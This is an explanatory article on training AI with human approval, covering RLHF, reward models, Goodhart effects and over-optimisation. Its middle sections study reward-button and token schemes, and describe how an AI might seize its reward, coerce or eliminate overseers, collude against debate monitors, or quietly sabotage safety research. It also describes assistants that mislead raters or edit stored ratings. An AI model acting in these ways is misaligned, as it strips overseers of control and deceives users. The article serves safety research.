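# Rewarding AI with approval: designs that make human approval the objective, and how such signals are gamed

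## What it means to reward an AI with approval

Approval-based training is a family of methods in which the score an AI system learns from is a person's judgment of its behaviour. The judgment may be a rating, a vote, a button press or a choice between two answers. These are all approval signals, which show how much an overseer likes what the system did or proposes to do. The overseer is whoever's approval counts, whether one person, a group, or another AI model standing in for people. Most leading chatbots have had some training of this kind.

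Approval is attractive as a reward because people can often recognise good work that they cannot define. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, gave the example of a robot that has to scramble an egg. It is unclear how to write a formula for a well-scrambled egg in terms of the robot's sensors, but almost anyone can look in the pan and judge the result.

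Take an AI assistant that sorts its user's mail, books travel and drafts documents. Every evening the user rates the day's work from 0 to 10, and the developers train the assistant to get high ratings.

### Learning from a score

The training method is reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a score. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains it with a thermostat. At each step, the thermostat reads the room's temperature (the state) and turns the heater on or off (the action). It receives a reward of 1 if the room is within two degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise. The rule that picks an action for each temperature is the policy. At first the policy is close to random, and the temperature swings wildly. The learning algorithm then makes the actions that led to reward more likely, and over many attempts the thermostat learns to turn the heater on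 when the room is cold and off when it is warm.

Actions also have delayed effects, so the algorithm usually adds up the rewards that follow an action, giving later ones less weight. The sum is r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ and so on, where the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose the assistant makes a choice on Monday and gets ratings of 6, 8 and 9 on Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday. With γ at 0.9, the total for that choice is 6 + 7.2 + 7.29, or 20.49. With γ at 0, the total is 6, because the Tuesday and Wednesday ratings are ignored. Training with γ at 0 is called myopic optimisation.

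### The number, the standard and the goal

People use the word "reward" for three different things, and a good deal of confusion comes from sliding between them.

One is the number that the learning algorithm receives, such as Monday's 6, and uses to adjust the policy. The assistant need not know that the number exists.

Another standard is the one the designers had in mind, which for the assistant is useful work. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) uses r* for the designer's true preferences and r̂ for the approximation that the agent optimises. The two differ because real preferences are complex and hard to specify exactly. The approximation is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what people want.

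A system trained on approval may not end up with approval as its goal. Joe Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) imagines developers who train an AI to get gold coins by rewarding it for gold coins. The resulting system may pursue gold coins, something else that happened to go along with coins during training, or the reward process itself. The rated assistant could likewise end up pursuing useful work, high ratings, or even long documents, if long documents happened to go with high ratings. Experiments are therefore needed to find out whether training on approval produces a system that cares about approval, which researchers study under the name of reward-seeking.

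Distinguishing the standard, the number and the learned goal helps to identify different kinds of failure. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, recount a classic case from a boat-racing game, where the agent was rewarded for collecting items as well as for winning. It circled one small area, collecting the same items over and over, and never finished the race. Here the number failed to match the standard. In goal misgeneralisation, the number can be right throughout training, but the agent learns the wrong goal. *CoinRun* (2023) describes such an agent as still acting capably in a new environment but appearing to optimise a different reward, so that its "behavioral objective" differs from the intended one.

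### Approval as an end and as a means

A goal is terminal for someone who wants it for its own sake, and instrumental for someone who wants it as a means to something else. Money is the standard instrumental good. Energy and computing power are instrumental too, and all three are material payoffs, meaning resources that help with many different goals. A rating of 9 out of 10 helps with far fewer, because nobody can spend it like money. It may still benefit an assistant, since a pleased user is less likely to switch the assistant off.

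Developers want useful work, and they collect approval ratings as a means to it, because ratings tend to go up when the work is good. If they make the rating the assistant's whole objective, something they wanted only as a means becomes the system's end. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, study a closely related mistake, in which a reward function mixes what people want for its own sake with what they want as a means. In their toy example, even a slight mixture is enough to make an optimiser perform badly when measured by the true reward. The example shows that this can happen but is little evidence of how often it does.

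### Rating one action at a time

The most direct way to use approval is to have a person score each action. *TAMER* (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement; Knox and Stone, 2008) replaced the task's reward function with a human trainer. Knox and Stone write, "Behavior is correct if and only if the human trainer deems it correct." Their trainers watched a program play Tetris and sent it positive or negative scores for where it put the pieces. A simple linear model learned to predict the score the trainer would give any placement, and the program chose the placement with the highest prediction.

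Nine people trained the program, four of them with no background in computer science. By the third game it cleared about 66 lines on average, while the quickest self-taught program in the comparison took 120 games to reach 50. The self-taught programs eventually played much better, and one cleared 586,103 lines after 3,000 games. Most of the human trainers stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they thought they could not improve the play further. Knox and Stone suspected that their simple learning rule was the reason the program did not improve further, so the result is better evidence that a program can learn quickly from approval than that approval limits how well it can eventually play.

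TAMER is myopic: it maximises the next score and ignores later ones, on the assumption that the trainer has already considered the long-term effects. A trainer who sees a Tetris piece placed badly, for example, gives a low score for the trouble it will cause ten pieces later. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) builds this foresight into its definition of approval feedback: if the human prefers one action to another in a given situation, all consequences considered, the preferred action gets the higher score. The learner can then set the discount factor γ to 0. Approval-directed agents, which Christiano proposed in 2014, also rely on ratings of actions. However, such a system can be no more far-sighted than its overseer, and the theoretical results of Uesato and colleagues assume an overseer who knows the environment well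 enough to score accurately.

People score an action against what they have come to expect. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, tested this with a virtual dog that had to walk to a goal without stepping on green squares. Online participants scored every step on a slider from −50 to 50. In the first two rounds, some saw a bad dog that walked straight over the green squares, some saw an adequate dog that took a detour, and some saw a good dog that took the best route. In the third round, every dog took the same detour. Its first step got a median score of +24 from people who had watched the bad dog, −23.5 from those who had watched the adequate one and −18 from those who had watched the good one. Similarly, a user who has had a poor AI assistant for a month may well give an 8 for work that would get a 6 from someone used to better.

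MacGlashan and colleagues built this habit into a learning algorithm called COACH, for Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans. It treats feedback as an estimate of the advantage of an action: how much better the results will be if the agent takes that action now, compared with carrying on as usual. Once the agent always takes the good action, the advantage falls to zero, which fits the way trainers taper off their praise. They used it to teach five behaviours to a small wheeled robot. (The COACH that Uesato and colleagues cite is a different method from 2015 with the same acronym.)

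The alternative is to treat praise as ordinary reward and add it up over time. MacGlashan and colleagues point to earlier work in which this produced "positive reward cycles". If the trainer praises the dog for every step towards the goal and stays silent when it steps away, the dog can collect more praise by pacing back and forth than by reaching the goal.

### From ratings to a model of preferences

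Scoring every action does not scale, because a modern system may need thousands of hours of practice. Christiano and colleagues got round this by training a second network, a reward model, to predict human judgments, and letting its predictions serve as the reward. This is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Three processes run side by side:

1. The policy acts, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to get more predicted reward.
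2. People watch pairs of clips of its behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and say which they prefer.
3. The reward model adjusts to fit all the comparisons collected so far.

Comparisons replaced scores because people were more consistent when comparing than when scoring. A simulated hopping robot learned to do backflips, a behaviour for which nobody had a reward function, from 900 comparisons collected in under an hour. On a set of simulated robotics tasks, training on 700 comparisons came close to matching training on the tasks' real reward. Overall, people had to judge less than 1% of what the agents did.

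The link between scores and choices is a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If the reward model gives behaviour A the score r(A) and behaviour B the score r(B), the predicted probability that a person prefers A is

P(A over B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a lead of 2 gives about 0.88, and a lead of 4 gives about 0.98. Chess ratings work the same way, with the gap between two players' ratings giving the odds of a win. During training, the model receives a penalty of −log P for each choice a person made, where P is the probability it gave that choice. If the model scores A 2 points above B, the penalty is about 0.13 when the person chose A and about 2.13 when the person chose B, so wrong predictions change the scores much more.

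The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding 100 to every score changes no prediction, as Lambert notes. The scores therefore have no natural zero, and a reward model can learn that one answer is better than another without learning whether either is good.

Christiano and colleagues found an early example of a reward model going wrong in a side experiment. When they collected all the comparisons at the start of training, the reward model captured only part of the task. In Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but never scored any, and repeated the same volley endlessly.

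For a language model, the action is a whole reply to a prompt, and the episode ends after the reward model scores that reply once. Developers also subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting model, to keep the policy from exploiting quirks of the reward model. In the standard version, the reply does not affect which prompt comes next, so training does not account for how the same user will feel tomorrow. The daily-rated assistant differs from this setup because it deals with the same person day after day.

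Approval is now only one part of the reward. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) distinguishes RLHF from verifiable rewards, where a program checks a mathematical answer or runs tests on code, and from rubric rewards, where a model grades a reply against written criteria. Developers can combine these in stages. According to *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek found that a model trained purely on rule-based rewards mixed languages in its answers, so for its R1 model it followed the verifiable rewards with preference-based training to correct this.

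They can also mix the rewards within one run. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, scored mathematics prompts with a checker that returned 1 or 0 and chat prompts with a reward model, whose scores they divided by 20 to bring the two scales closer together. They then compared the pure versions on a small model:

| Training | Mathematics (MATH500) | Open-ended chat (AlpacaEval 2) |
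|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 71.6 | 4.3 |
| Maths prompts, answer checker | 79.8 | 29.9 |
| Half and half, each with its own reward | 81.0 | 46.5 |
| Chat prompts, reward model only | 79.2 | 61.2 |

Surprisingly, the model in the last row, which learned only from predicted approval of its chat replies and never saw a correct answer, did almost as well at mathematics as one trained on checked answers. Predicted approval evidently carries some information about sound reasoning as well as style. The chat scores are a little less reliable than the mathematics scores because another language model judged the chat replies.

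### Four ways to a higher rating

Suppose the assistant's average rating climbs from 6 in March to 9 in June. The work may have improved, or it may only look as if it has. The user may have become easier to please, or something may have changed the stored number. The learning algorithm gets the same 9 in all four cases and reinforces whatever behaviour came before it.

Reward hacking means getting high reward through behaviour that the designers would reject if they understood it. For example, an assistant hacks its reward when it gets a high score for a confident, neatly formatted summary of documents it never opened.

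Influencing the overseer means raising approval by changing what the overseer wants, believes or tends to rate highly. Uesato and colleagues describe an assistant that shifts its user towards preferences that are easier to satisfy, or towards giving high ratings in general.

Reward tampering means raising reward by altering the process that produces, records or transmits it. For example, an assistant that can edit the file where its ratings are stored can change a 6 to a 9 without making anyone more satisfied with its work.

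Reward hacking is the general term, and the other two are kinds of it that call for different remedies. The two can overlap, since a misleading summary also works through the user's beliefs and could be classed as influence. One workable test is whether the user would rate the same honest work differently the next day. They would if their standards had shifted, but not if a summary had only misled them.

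## Why make approval the final goal instead of resources

A developer who wants an AI system to cooperate can offer it something it wants. If it wants resources, the developer may have to offer an absurd amount. In Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill imagine an AI that values resources in proportion to their quantity and believes it has a 50% chance of taking over the universe. To make cooperation more attractive than attempting a takeover, people would have to offer it more than half the universe. The AI might well not believe the offer, and if it did receive half the universe, it would be well placed to take the rest.

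A rating of 10 out of 10 costs nothing to give. This is the attraction of building a system that wants an approval signal for its own sake, and then paying it in that signal. The argument goes like this:

1. Approval signals cost almost nothing to give.
2. The designers control the supply.
3. A system that wants only the signal has no use for resources of its own.
4. So the cheapest way for it to get what it wants is to do what the designers ask.

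Pressing a button to signal approval takes a second, but deciding whether to press it may take much more work. For example, checking whether a year's work deserved approval can take a team of lawyers and accountants.

The designers' control over the supply of approval depends on what the system can do. If approval comes from pressing a button, they control it only while the system can't reach the button, copy it or persuade its guard to press it. Outsiders can also promise to press the button, and if the system will work for so small a reward, they may find it easy to recruit.

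The weakest part of the argument is the claim that such a system has no use for resources, and the simplest version of the design shows why.

### The reward button

In *Reward button alignment* (2025), Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of AI that learns the way brains do, considers a future system whose reward is wired to a button on a wall. The designers get the system to want the button pressed, then offer presses in exchange for work. The system keeps learning as it acts, builds a model of the world, and picks plans with a value function, a learned estimate of how good each prospect is.

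The training would go roughly as follows:

1. The system learns a good deal about the world first, for example from videos, so that it can understand what a button press is.
2. The designers turn down or remove other sources of reward, such as curiosity, and reset the value function to zero.
3. They press the button a few times while the system watches on a video feed. Telling it about the button is not enough, just as people get addicted to drugs by taking them and not by hearing about them.
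4. They keep every promise to press, so that the system comes to trust their offers.

Byrnes expects this to work because a button press is conspicuous and always comes immediately before the reward, so the learning algorithm can easily connect the two. An abstract goal such as helpfulness would be much harder to instil. The AI also shouldn't need millions of repetitions, since one good meal is enough to make a person plan to return to a restaurant.

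One reader objected that human addicts often wish they could stop wanting the drug, or look for a better one, and that a clever system might likewise try to remove its craving or pursue something that only resembles a button press. Byrnes replied that people want to quit because of their other drives, which the designers would have removed from the system, and that a system that never stops learning would soon learn that the substitutes are less rewarding than expected. Both sides are reasoning by analogy with people, because nobody has built such a system.

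A system like this could be very useful for a while. In Byrnes's example, the owner gives it $100,000 and promises to press the button if the owner can later withdraw $1 billion from the same account. The owner waits a year after the withdrawal before pressing the button, and uses the time to look for law-breaking or other tricks. This takes no special skill at overseeing AI. It does assume that the system can't yet brainwash its owner or steal the button, which Byrnes admits is rather implausible for anything that can make a billion dollars by itself. Asking for a successful app would be more realistic.

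The designers could also offer button presses for a better plan to make AI safe, so that the button only has to work until they have a replacement. Byrnes thinks this could fail because the system might produce a plan that convinces people but doesn't work, or find that seizing the button is easier than solving the problem. Having two copies debate each other's plans could help with bad plans, but both copies would benefit from controlling the buttons, so they have a reason to work together against the people running the debate.

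Despite all this, Byrnes calls it "a terrible plan" because once the system can seize the button, it will try to. It is hard to predict what it would do next, but it might force people to press the button repeatedly, drug them so that they want to, or build a robot to press it. It would probably also try to get rid of anyone who could interfere. Byrnes also has a moral worry, since making a possibly conscious system crave something and then rationing it looks a lot like getting a person addicted in order to control them.

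### Why an unlimited want leads back to resources

If the system with the button wants as many presses as possible, for as long as possible, it will have uses for money, land and computing power, even though it was never trained to want them.

The button can be pressed next year only if it works, its wiring is intact, it has electricity, and someone is alive and willing to press it. Any of these conditions can fail. For example, the owner may die, go bankrupt, lose interest or switch to a newer system. Spare parts, guards and a private power station would all make failure less likely. More buttons, and more machines to press them, would also increase presses per second. Since some risk always remains and another button can always be added, more resources are always useful to the system. The people who control the button are also a risk, because they can stop pressing it whenever they like.

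Omohundro (2008) argued in *The basic AI drives* that AI systems with harmless goals can still be harmful, because advanced systems of any design will tend towards certain behaviours unless someone deliberately counteracts them. Benson-Tilsen and Soares list acquiring computing power and amassing resources among these behaviours in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*. Giving an AI a final goal that takes few resources to achieve therefore does not remove its motive to acquire more resources.

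Asking for a fixed number of presses does not completely solve the problem. *Superintelligence 12*, from an online reading group on Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, gives the example of an agent whose only goal is to make ten paperclips. It may still take over resources without end, because it can never be certain that it has made ten, and checking again is always worth a little more to it than stopping. The agent needs a reason to hold back, such as something it would lose by taking more resources.

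Shortening the system's horizon may work better. A system that cares only about the button press for its current task has no reason to protect next year's presses. Another reader of Byrnes's post suggested that such short-sighted reward-seeking systems might be safer in the near term than the alternatives, since they would be less likely to scheme for long-run goals. But it is hard to keep the horizon short in a system that works for months and remembers what it did.

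### Bounded and unbounded wants

The effect of limiting how many button presses a system wants is easiest to see with numbers. Suppose the system gets 1,000 presses for obeying, a billion for successfully seizing the button, and none for trying to seize it and failing.

If the system simply counts presses, a seizure that succeeds with probability p is worth p × 1,000,000,000 presses, which is more than 1,000 whenever p is above one in a million. Promising more presses helps only a little. If the designers promised a million, seizure would still be the better option at any chance above one in a thousand, and a system with enough resources could aim for far more than a billion. As Thornley and MacAskill point out, when there is no upper limit on how much an AI can value an outcome, some possible prize will always tempt it to rebel, however generous the offer and however slim its chances of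 success.

Now suppose the system's desire for presses has an upper limit, with 1 for complete satisfaction and 0 for no presses at all. Obeying brings the system to 0.99 if the designers reward it, and it is 90% sure that they will, so obeying is worth 0.9 × 0.99, or 0.891. A successful seizure can't be worth more than 1, so an attempt is worth at most p, its chance of success. Seizure is the better choice only if p is above about 0.89.

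Alex Mallen's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* (Redwood Research, 2026) gives the general rule that a takeover is unattractive to an AI system as long as the chance of success is lower than the system's level of satisfaction multiplied by the system's confidence that the developers will pay. The table shows the effect of changing the assumptions.

| What the system wants and believes | Value of obeying | Value of a successful seizure | Seizure pays above |
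|---|---|---|---|
| Presses without limit, certain of payment | 1,000 | 1,000,000,000 | 0.000001 |
| Bounded want, 99% satisfied, 90% sure of payment | 0.891 | 1 | 0.89 |
| Bounded want, 99% satisfied, 50% sure of payment | 0.495 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Bounded want, 50% satisfied, 90% sure of payment | 0.45 | 1 | 0.45 |
| As in the second row, but only seizure can provide a tenth of what it wants | 0.80 | 1 | 0.80 |

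So the high threshold depends on a bounded want, trust in whoever gives the reward, and the absence of other ambitious goals. The bound matters most, since removing it lowers the threshold almost to zero, while cutting the system's trust from 90% to 50% lowers it from 0.89 to about 0.5. If the system has another goal that is unbounded, the first row applies again, however satisfied the system is with its presses.

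An AI's capability also affects whether it cooperates. Shulman (2010) argued in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks* that whether an AI turns to aggression depends mainly on how much it expects to gain from cooperation relative to conflict. An AI that could plausibly but not confidently threaten humanity is therefore less dangerous, both because it is less likely to win and because it has less motive to fight. By the same reasoning, no amount of satisfaction will restrain a system that is certain to win unless it is equally certain of its reward for cooperating.

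### Reward tokens

In a passage of *Superintelligence* that Byrnes quotes at length, Bostrom had already described giving an AI a limited desire for a reward that takes few resources to provide. This is an example of what Bostrom calls incentive methods. *Superintelligence 13*, from the same reading group, explains that these methods arrange an AI's environment so that cooperation is in its interest.

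He begins with an AI whose final goal is that a certain red button never be pressed. The button need not do anything, and could even be a lump of Play-Doh. The AI only needs to believe that behaving well makes the button less likely to be pressed.

Bostrom then replaces the button with "cryptographic reward tokens", secret sequences of numbers generated before the AI exists. The AI is built to value these tokens but can't produce them itself. The designers hand them out at a steady rate while the AI cooperates, and store the rest where they can quickly destroy them if it tries to take them. The cryptography doesn't stop the AI from breaking into the store or threatening its guards, so the design also relies on the guards being able to destroy the tokens in time.

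The bound comes from steep discounting. The first token gives the AI 99% of all the satisfaction it could ever have, the second gives 99% of what remains, and so on. The tokens are worth 0.99, 0.0099, 0.000099 and so on, and their sum never exceeds 1. A scheme to capture a billion future tokens is therefore worth very little compared with the next token.

Bostrom supposes that rebelling carries at least a 2% risk of losing the next token and that cooperating carries less than a 1% risk. If losing that token also means losing all the later ones, cooperating is worth slightly more. It is worth more than 0.99 × 0.99, or 0.9801, counting only the next token, while rebelling is worth at most 0.98 × 1, or 0.98, counting all of them. The comparison is the same for each later token, on a scale a hundred times smaller.

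That shrinking scale is a weakness if the AI has any other goal. After three tokens, all the remaining ones together are worth a millionth of the original total. A side goal that was worth a millionth of that total at the start, and hardly affected the AI's behaviour, would now count for as much as all the remaining tokens combined. The design works only if the AI has no goal besides tokens, or if the designers can periodically restore the value it places on getting more of them.

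Bostrom's own first worry was that the AI might not trust its operators to hand over the tokens. They might change their minds, raise the standard, fail to notice good work or become unable to deliver. If the AI thinks these risks together are greater than the risk of seizing the tokens, it will try to seize them. Byrnes adds that the passage is dated because it assumes designers can write a final goal directly into an AI, whereas today they can only train one and hope that it learned the right thing. He thinks training could still produce an AI that wants tokens, and that the designers could split control among several people so that no single person could release them. Even so, he rates the result as only marginally better than a button on a wall.

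### Satisfying the wants a system already has

Mallen proposes that developers satisfy unintended wants that training may already have given a system, such as a wish for high scores, rather than build in a want for signals. Developers would satisfy only the wants that are easy to satisfy, and only as long as they don't catch the system behaving dangerously. Mallen compares these wants to hunger, which has nothing to do with whether someone is good. Well-fed people can be decent, but almost anyone will lie or steal if there is no other way to eat.

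The developers first have to find out how much is enough:

1. They take a task of the kind the system does in real use.
2. They fix a neutral outcome for occasions when they catch it misbehaving, such as the average reward from its last 10,000 training steps.
3. They choose how satisfied they want it to be, for example 0.99.
4. They look for a payment, called S, that makes the system indifferent between two offers. One is S for certain, perhaps with a bonus for good work. The other is a 99% chance of whatever cheap thing it wants most, with the neutral outcome otherwise.
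5. They repeat this on other tasks until they can predict S for a new one.

The system's choice between the two offers measures its satisfaction. If it is indifferent between getting S for certain and a 99% chance of the best outcome, then S is worth 0.99 on a scale from 0 (the neutral outcome) to 1 (the best outcome). The developers have to make the offers honestly and deliver what the system picks. Once the system is in use, it receives S on each task as long as it appears to cooperate.

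Small differences in what an AI system wants can greatly change how hard it is to satisfy. A system that wants a grader to record a high score is very easy to satisfy. One that wants training to reinforce its behaviour takes more effort, because the developers have to compute a training update for each task, though they can discard the updated copy afterwards. It is not easy to satisfy a system that wants influence, such as having the updated copy do the company's most important work, or one that wants high scores as a means to long-term power.

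Mallen illustrates the benefits with Alex, a fictional AI invented by researcher Ajeya Cotra. Alex cheats to get more reward. Its developers catch some of the cheating and train against it, which leaves Alex cheating in ways they don't catch, and eventually it takes over. If they had instead given Alex full reward for every task on which they didn't catch it undermining them, it would have had little to gain from a takeover. It would also have had a reason to admit what it wanted, because admitting it would have been the way to get reward.

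A satisfied system, one already assured of a high score, might also do better work. A system still seeking a high score has reason to work well when people can check the results, but less reason when it can get the score another way. AI safety research often poses this problem, because people can't check it closely and an AI may be able to score well without doing it properly. If the score is already assured, any genuine wish to help has more influence on what the system does.

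A satisfied system might stop trying, since the wish for a high score may be what keeps it going after its code has failed the tests ten times. Some people who gave Mallen feedback thought the proposal would almost certainly fail because of lost usefulness, while others saw no reason to expect any loss. Extra training might restore the effort, but it might do so by making the system want more, so that rewards that used to satisfy it no longer do.

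It is also hard to find out what a system wants. Mallen tried a rough version of the procedure on Claude Opus 4.6, offering it a choice between a $50 charity donation, plus $5 for good work, and a 90% chance of something inexpensive that it wanted more. In two conversations the model denied having such preferences, although in one it chose the donation anyway. The model may have been right about itself, or it may have learned that such wants look bad, and two conversations are too few to tell. Trust is also a problem, because developers control nearly everything an AI sees, including its evidence that they have kept past promises. An AI that judges lotteries sensibly may still be overconfident about its chances in a real takeover.

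Satisfying the wants that are easy to meet could even make things worse. Suppose that 90% of a system's motivation is a wish for reward and 10% is a wish for power. Mallen warns that once the reward is assured, the wish for power is left to guide the system's behaviour. The last row of the table suggests that such a system would still avoid openly seizing power, because that would put its reward at risk. But if the developers would almost never notice a subtle flaw in a piece of safety research, the system could serve its wish for power by quietly sabotaging that research, with hardly any risk to its reward.

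For these reasons Mallen recommends the approach mainly for early systems that largely want to help and could not yet take over. Vastly more powerful systems would probably still take control. Even for early systems, the approach is a backup to preventing unintended wants.

### Paying in points or in money

Thornley and MacAskill consider rewarding AIs with "points", a score that the developers control, and decide against it. They acknowledge that points would cost developers very little, but worry that an AI trained to be content with a modest number of points may also want unlimited amounts of something else, such as paperclips. It would then gamble on a takeover to get them.

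Thornley and MacAskill prefer to train AIs to be easily satisfied with money and other real resources. Resources can be turned into almost anything, so an AI's attitude to them depends on everything else it wants. An AI that wants unlimited paperclips, knows that each extra dollar buys one more, and acts sensibly on that knowledge can't be easily satisfied with dollars. If training makes it easily satisfied, its wants, its knowledge or its good sense must have changed. Thornley and MacAskill guess that its wants would change, because an AI that was confused about money or acted irrationally would do badly in the rest of its training. The argument is plausible, but it is still a conjecture about how training works.

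The target they suggest is a utility function, a formula for how much the AI values each level of wealth w in dollars:

u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w)

The AI's utility rises quickly with money and then flattens out. It is 0.63 at $100 and 0.993 at $500, and even the whole universe can't raise it above 1. If the AI sees a 50% chance of a successful takeover and a 51% chance that people will pay what they promise, it will cooperate for about $394, or roughly 10 cents a day. Outside bidders are unlikely to hire it away, since it would turn down a 50% chance of the universe from a stranger for a 51% chance of $394 from its developers.

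This weakens the original case for making approval a final goal. Button presses seemed attractive because they are much easier to provide than resources, but that advantage comes mostly from limiting how much the AI wants. A small amount of resources is enough to motivate an AI if the limit is strict enough, and wanting only button presses doesn't make an AI safe if it wants an unlimited number of them.

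Current models are far from such a limit. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) measured how much of a gamble's expected value models would give up to avoid the risk. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5 gave up about 5% at the lowest stakes and about 15% when the stakes reached $10 million. A model that gives up 15% would swap an even chance of $10 million for about $4.25 million, while an AI with the utility function above would swap it for $69.

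*Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) reports that training made models of 9 to 31 billion parameters more risk-averse, even in kinds of situations they had not trained on. It left open whether their preferences were consistent enough for anyone to buy their cooperation. Thornley and MacAskill also report early experiments in which caution learned on small gambles carried over substantially, though imperfectly, to astronomically large ones. But these tests used hypothetical offers, and nobody can safely test a model with a real chance to take over.

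Whoever rewards an AI with presses, tokens or dollars has to be able to tell good work from bad. Bostrom listed this among the problems with his tokens, and Thornley and MacAskill suggest paying later for work that is hard to judge. If the AI discounts future money at 10% a year, a five-year wait raises the payment it needs from $394 to about $633. The user in the earlier example rates an assistant every evening, so has to judge the work the same day, mostly by how it looks.

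## When high approval stops tracking good work

The user who rates the AI assistant each evening has not read the ten reports it summarised that day, so a fluent summary with a serious error may get a 9. The approval is mistaken, even though nobody has changed the user's standards or altered the stored ratings. Training on it makes such errors more common.

### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people put pressure on them to control something. Goodhart's law is now better known as the adage "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Embedded Agency* (2019) recounts that David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four mechanisms behind it in 2018.

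Regressional Goodhart comes from an imperfect correlation between a score and the quality it is meant to measure. A basketball coach who picks players by height alone will do better than by picking at random, but the tallest candidate is probably not the best one. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives a formula for the simple case in which a score is true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed. If quality and noise have equal variance, an answer that scores 4 points above average is expected to be only 2 points above average in true quality.

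Extremal Goodhart happens when optimisation pushes a measure outside the range where it tracked the goal. Suppose that, among the answers people compared, longer ones were always better. A reward model will learn to favour length, and training will then produce answers far longer than any that people judged, even though the extra length no longer helps.

Causal Goodhart happens when the measure and the goal are correlated but the measure does not cause the goal. For example, informative answers tend to be long, but padding an answer does not make it informative.

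*The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises adversarial Goodhart as someone deliberately gaming a measure. With a reward model, the policy would actively manipulate the model's scores. Gao and colleagues thought their 2022 policies were too weak to do this, and warned that their results might not hold for stronger ones.

If ordinary noise were the only problem, true quality would keep rising with the score, however slowly. When quality falls as the score rises, either something other than noise is causing the drop or the noise has unusually large extremes.

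### How rarely a proxy is safe

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, set out to say when optimising a proxy could never do harm. They call a proxy and a true reward hackable if some change of policy raises the first and lowers the second. If J(π) is the average total reward of a policy π, this means that there are two policies π and π′ for which

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

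In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to its owner. If the owner rewards it only for the attic and the bedroom, the proxy is unhackable, because no choice of rooms scores higher than another while being worth less. If the owner rewards it only for the attic, the proxy is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, although those two rooms are worth twice as much.

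Even the safe version fails if the robot can act at random. Suppose one robot cleans the kitchen every day and the attic one day in ten. Its work is worth 1.1 points a day, but the proxy gives it 0.1. A lazier robot cleans only the attic, every other day. Its work is worth 0.5 points a day and the proxy gives it 0.5, so it ranks above the first robot.

Skalse and colleagues proved that this problem is general. Over all policies that can choose actions at random, a proxy is unhackable only if it and the true reward order all policies identically, or if one of the two is constant. Considering only policies that already score well does not help. For any finite set of policies, some useful unhackable proxy exists, but a neural network's action probabilities can vary continuously, so its possible policies are not a finite set.

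The definition is very strict, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge. A reward for washing dishes counts as hackable because a robot could, in principle, solve climate change and leave the dishes dirty, though no training run would produce that behavior. The theorem shows that for almost any proxy, some possible behavior would make it go wrong, but not that training will lead to that behavior.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses a more forgiving standard, which starts from a base policy such as ordinary human driving. A proxy is good if it correlates with the true reward over the base policy's behaviour. Reward hacking occurs when optimising that proxy leaves the true reward lower than under the base policy. In a traffic example, higher average speed correlates with shorter commutes among human drivers, but a policy that optimises average speed can do worse than those drivers. For a chatbot,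 a natural base policy is the model before its approval training.

### The over-optimisation curve

Gao and colleagues measured how far answers can be optimised against a reward model before their quality falls. Because human judgments are expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges and treated its scores as true quality. They used it to pick the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those choices. They then optimised answers against a smaller model and tracked the large model's scores.

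The simplest method is best-of-n: generate n answers and keep the one with the highest score. As n grows, the chosen answers become less like typical ones. KL divergence measures this drift by comparing, on a logarithmic scale, how likely the new and the old policy are to give each answer. For best-of-n it is ln n − (n − 1)/n. If d is its square root, true quality follows the formula

quality = d(α − βd)

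Quality is 0 at the start, α sets how fast it first rises, and β sets how fast the reward model's errors eat into the gain. With α at 1 and β at 0.1, the curve looks like this:

| Answers to choose from | KL divergence | d | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.04 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.4 | 1.84 |
| 60,000 | 10 | 3.2 | 2.16 |
| about 200 billion | 25 | 5 | 2.5 |
| about 7 × 10⁴³ | 100 | 10 | 0 |

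Quality peaks at d = 5 and falls back to zero at d = 10, where the chosen answer is no better than the first one. With these values, nobody could generate enough answers to reach either point by best-of-n. The largest run by Gao and colleagues used 60,000. With a worse reward model, quality peaks at a lower d. If β were 0.25, the peak would be at d = 2, which takes only about 150 answers. The small model's score keeps rising roughly in proportion to d throughout, so a developer who watched only that score would not notice the decline in quality.

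For reinforcement learning, the term βd in the bracket becomes β log d, and the policy has to drift further both to gain quality and to lose it. Larger reward models had a smaller β. Reward models that learned from fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters peaked at about the same distance as one with 1.2 billion, so the larger policy did not exploit the reward model faster. The formula also implies that fresh feedback should help, because splitting training into k rounds, with a new reward model for each, would add βd log k to the final quality if the coefficients stayed the same.

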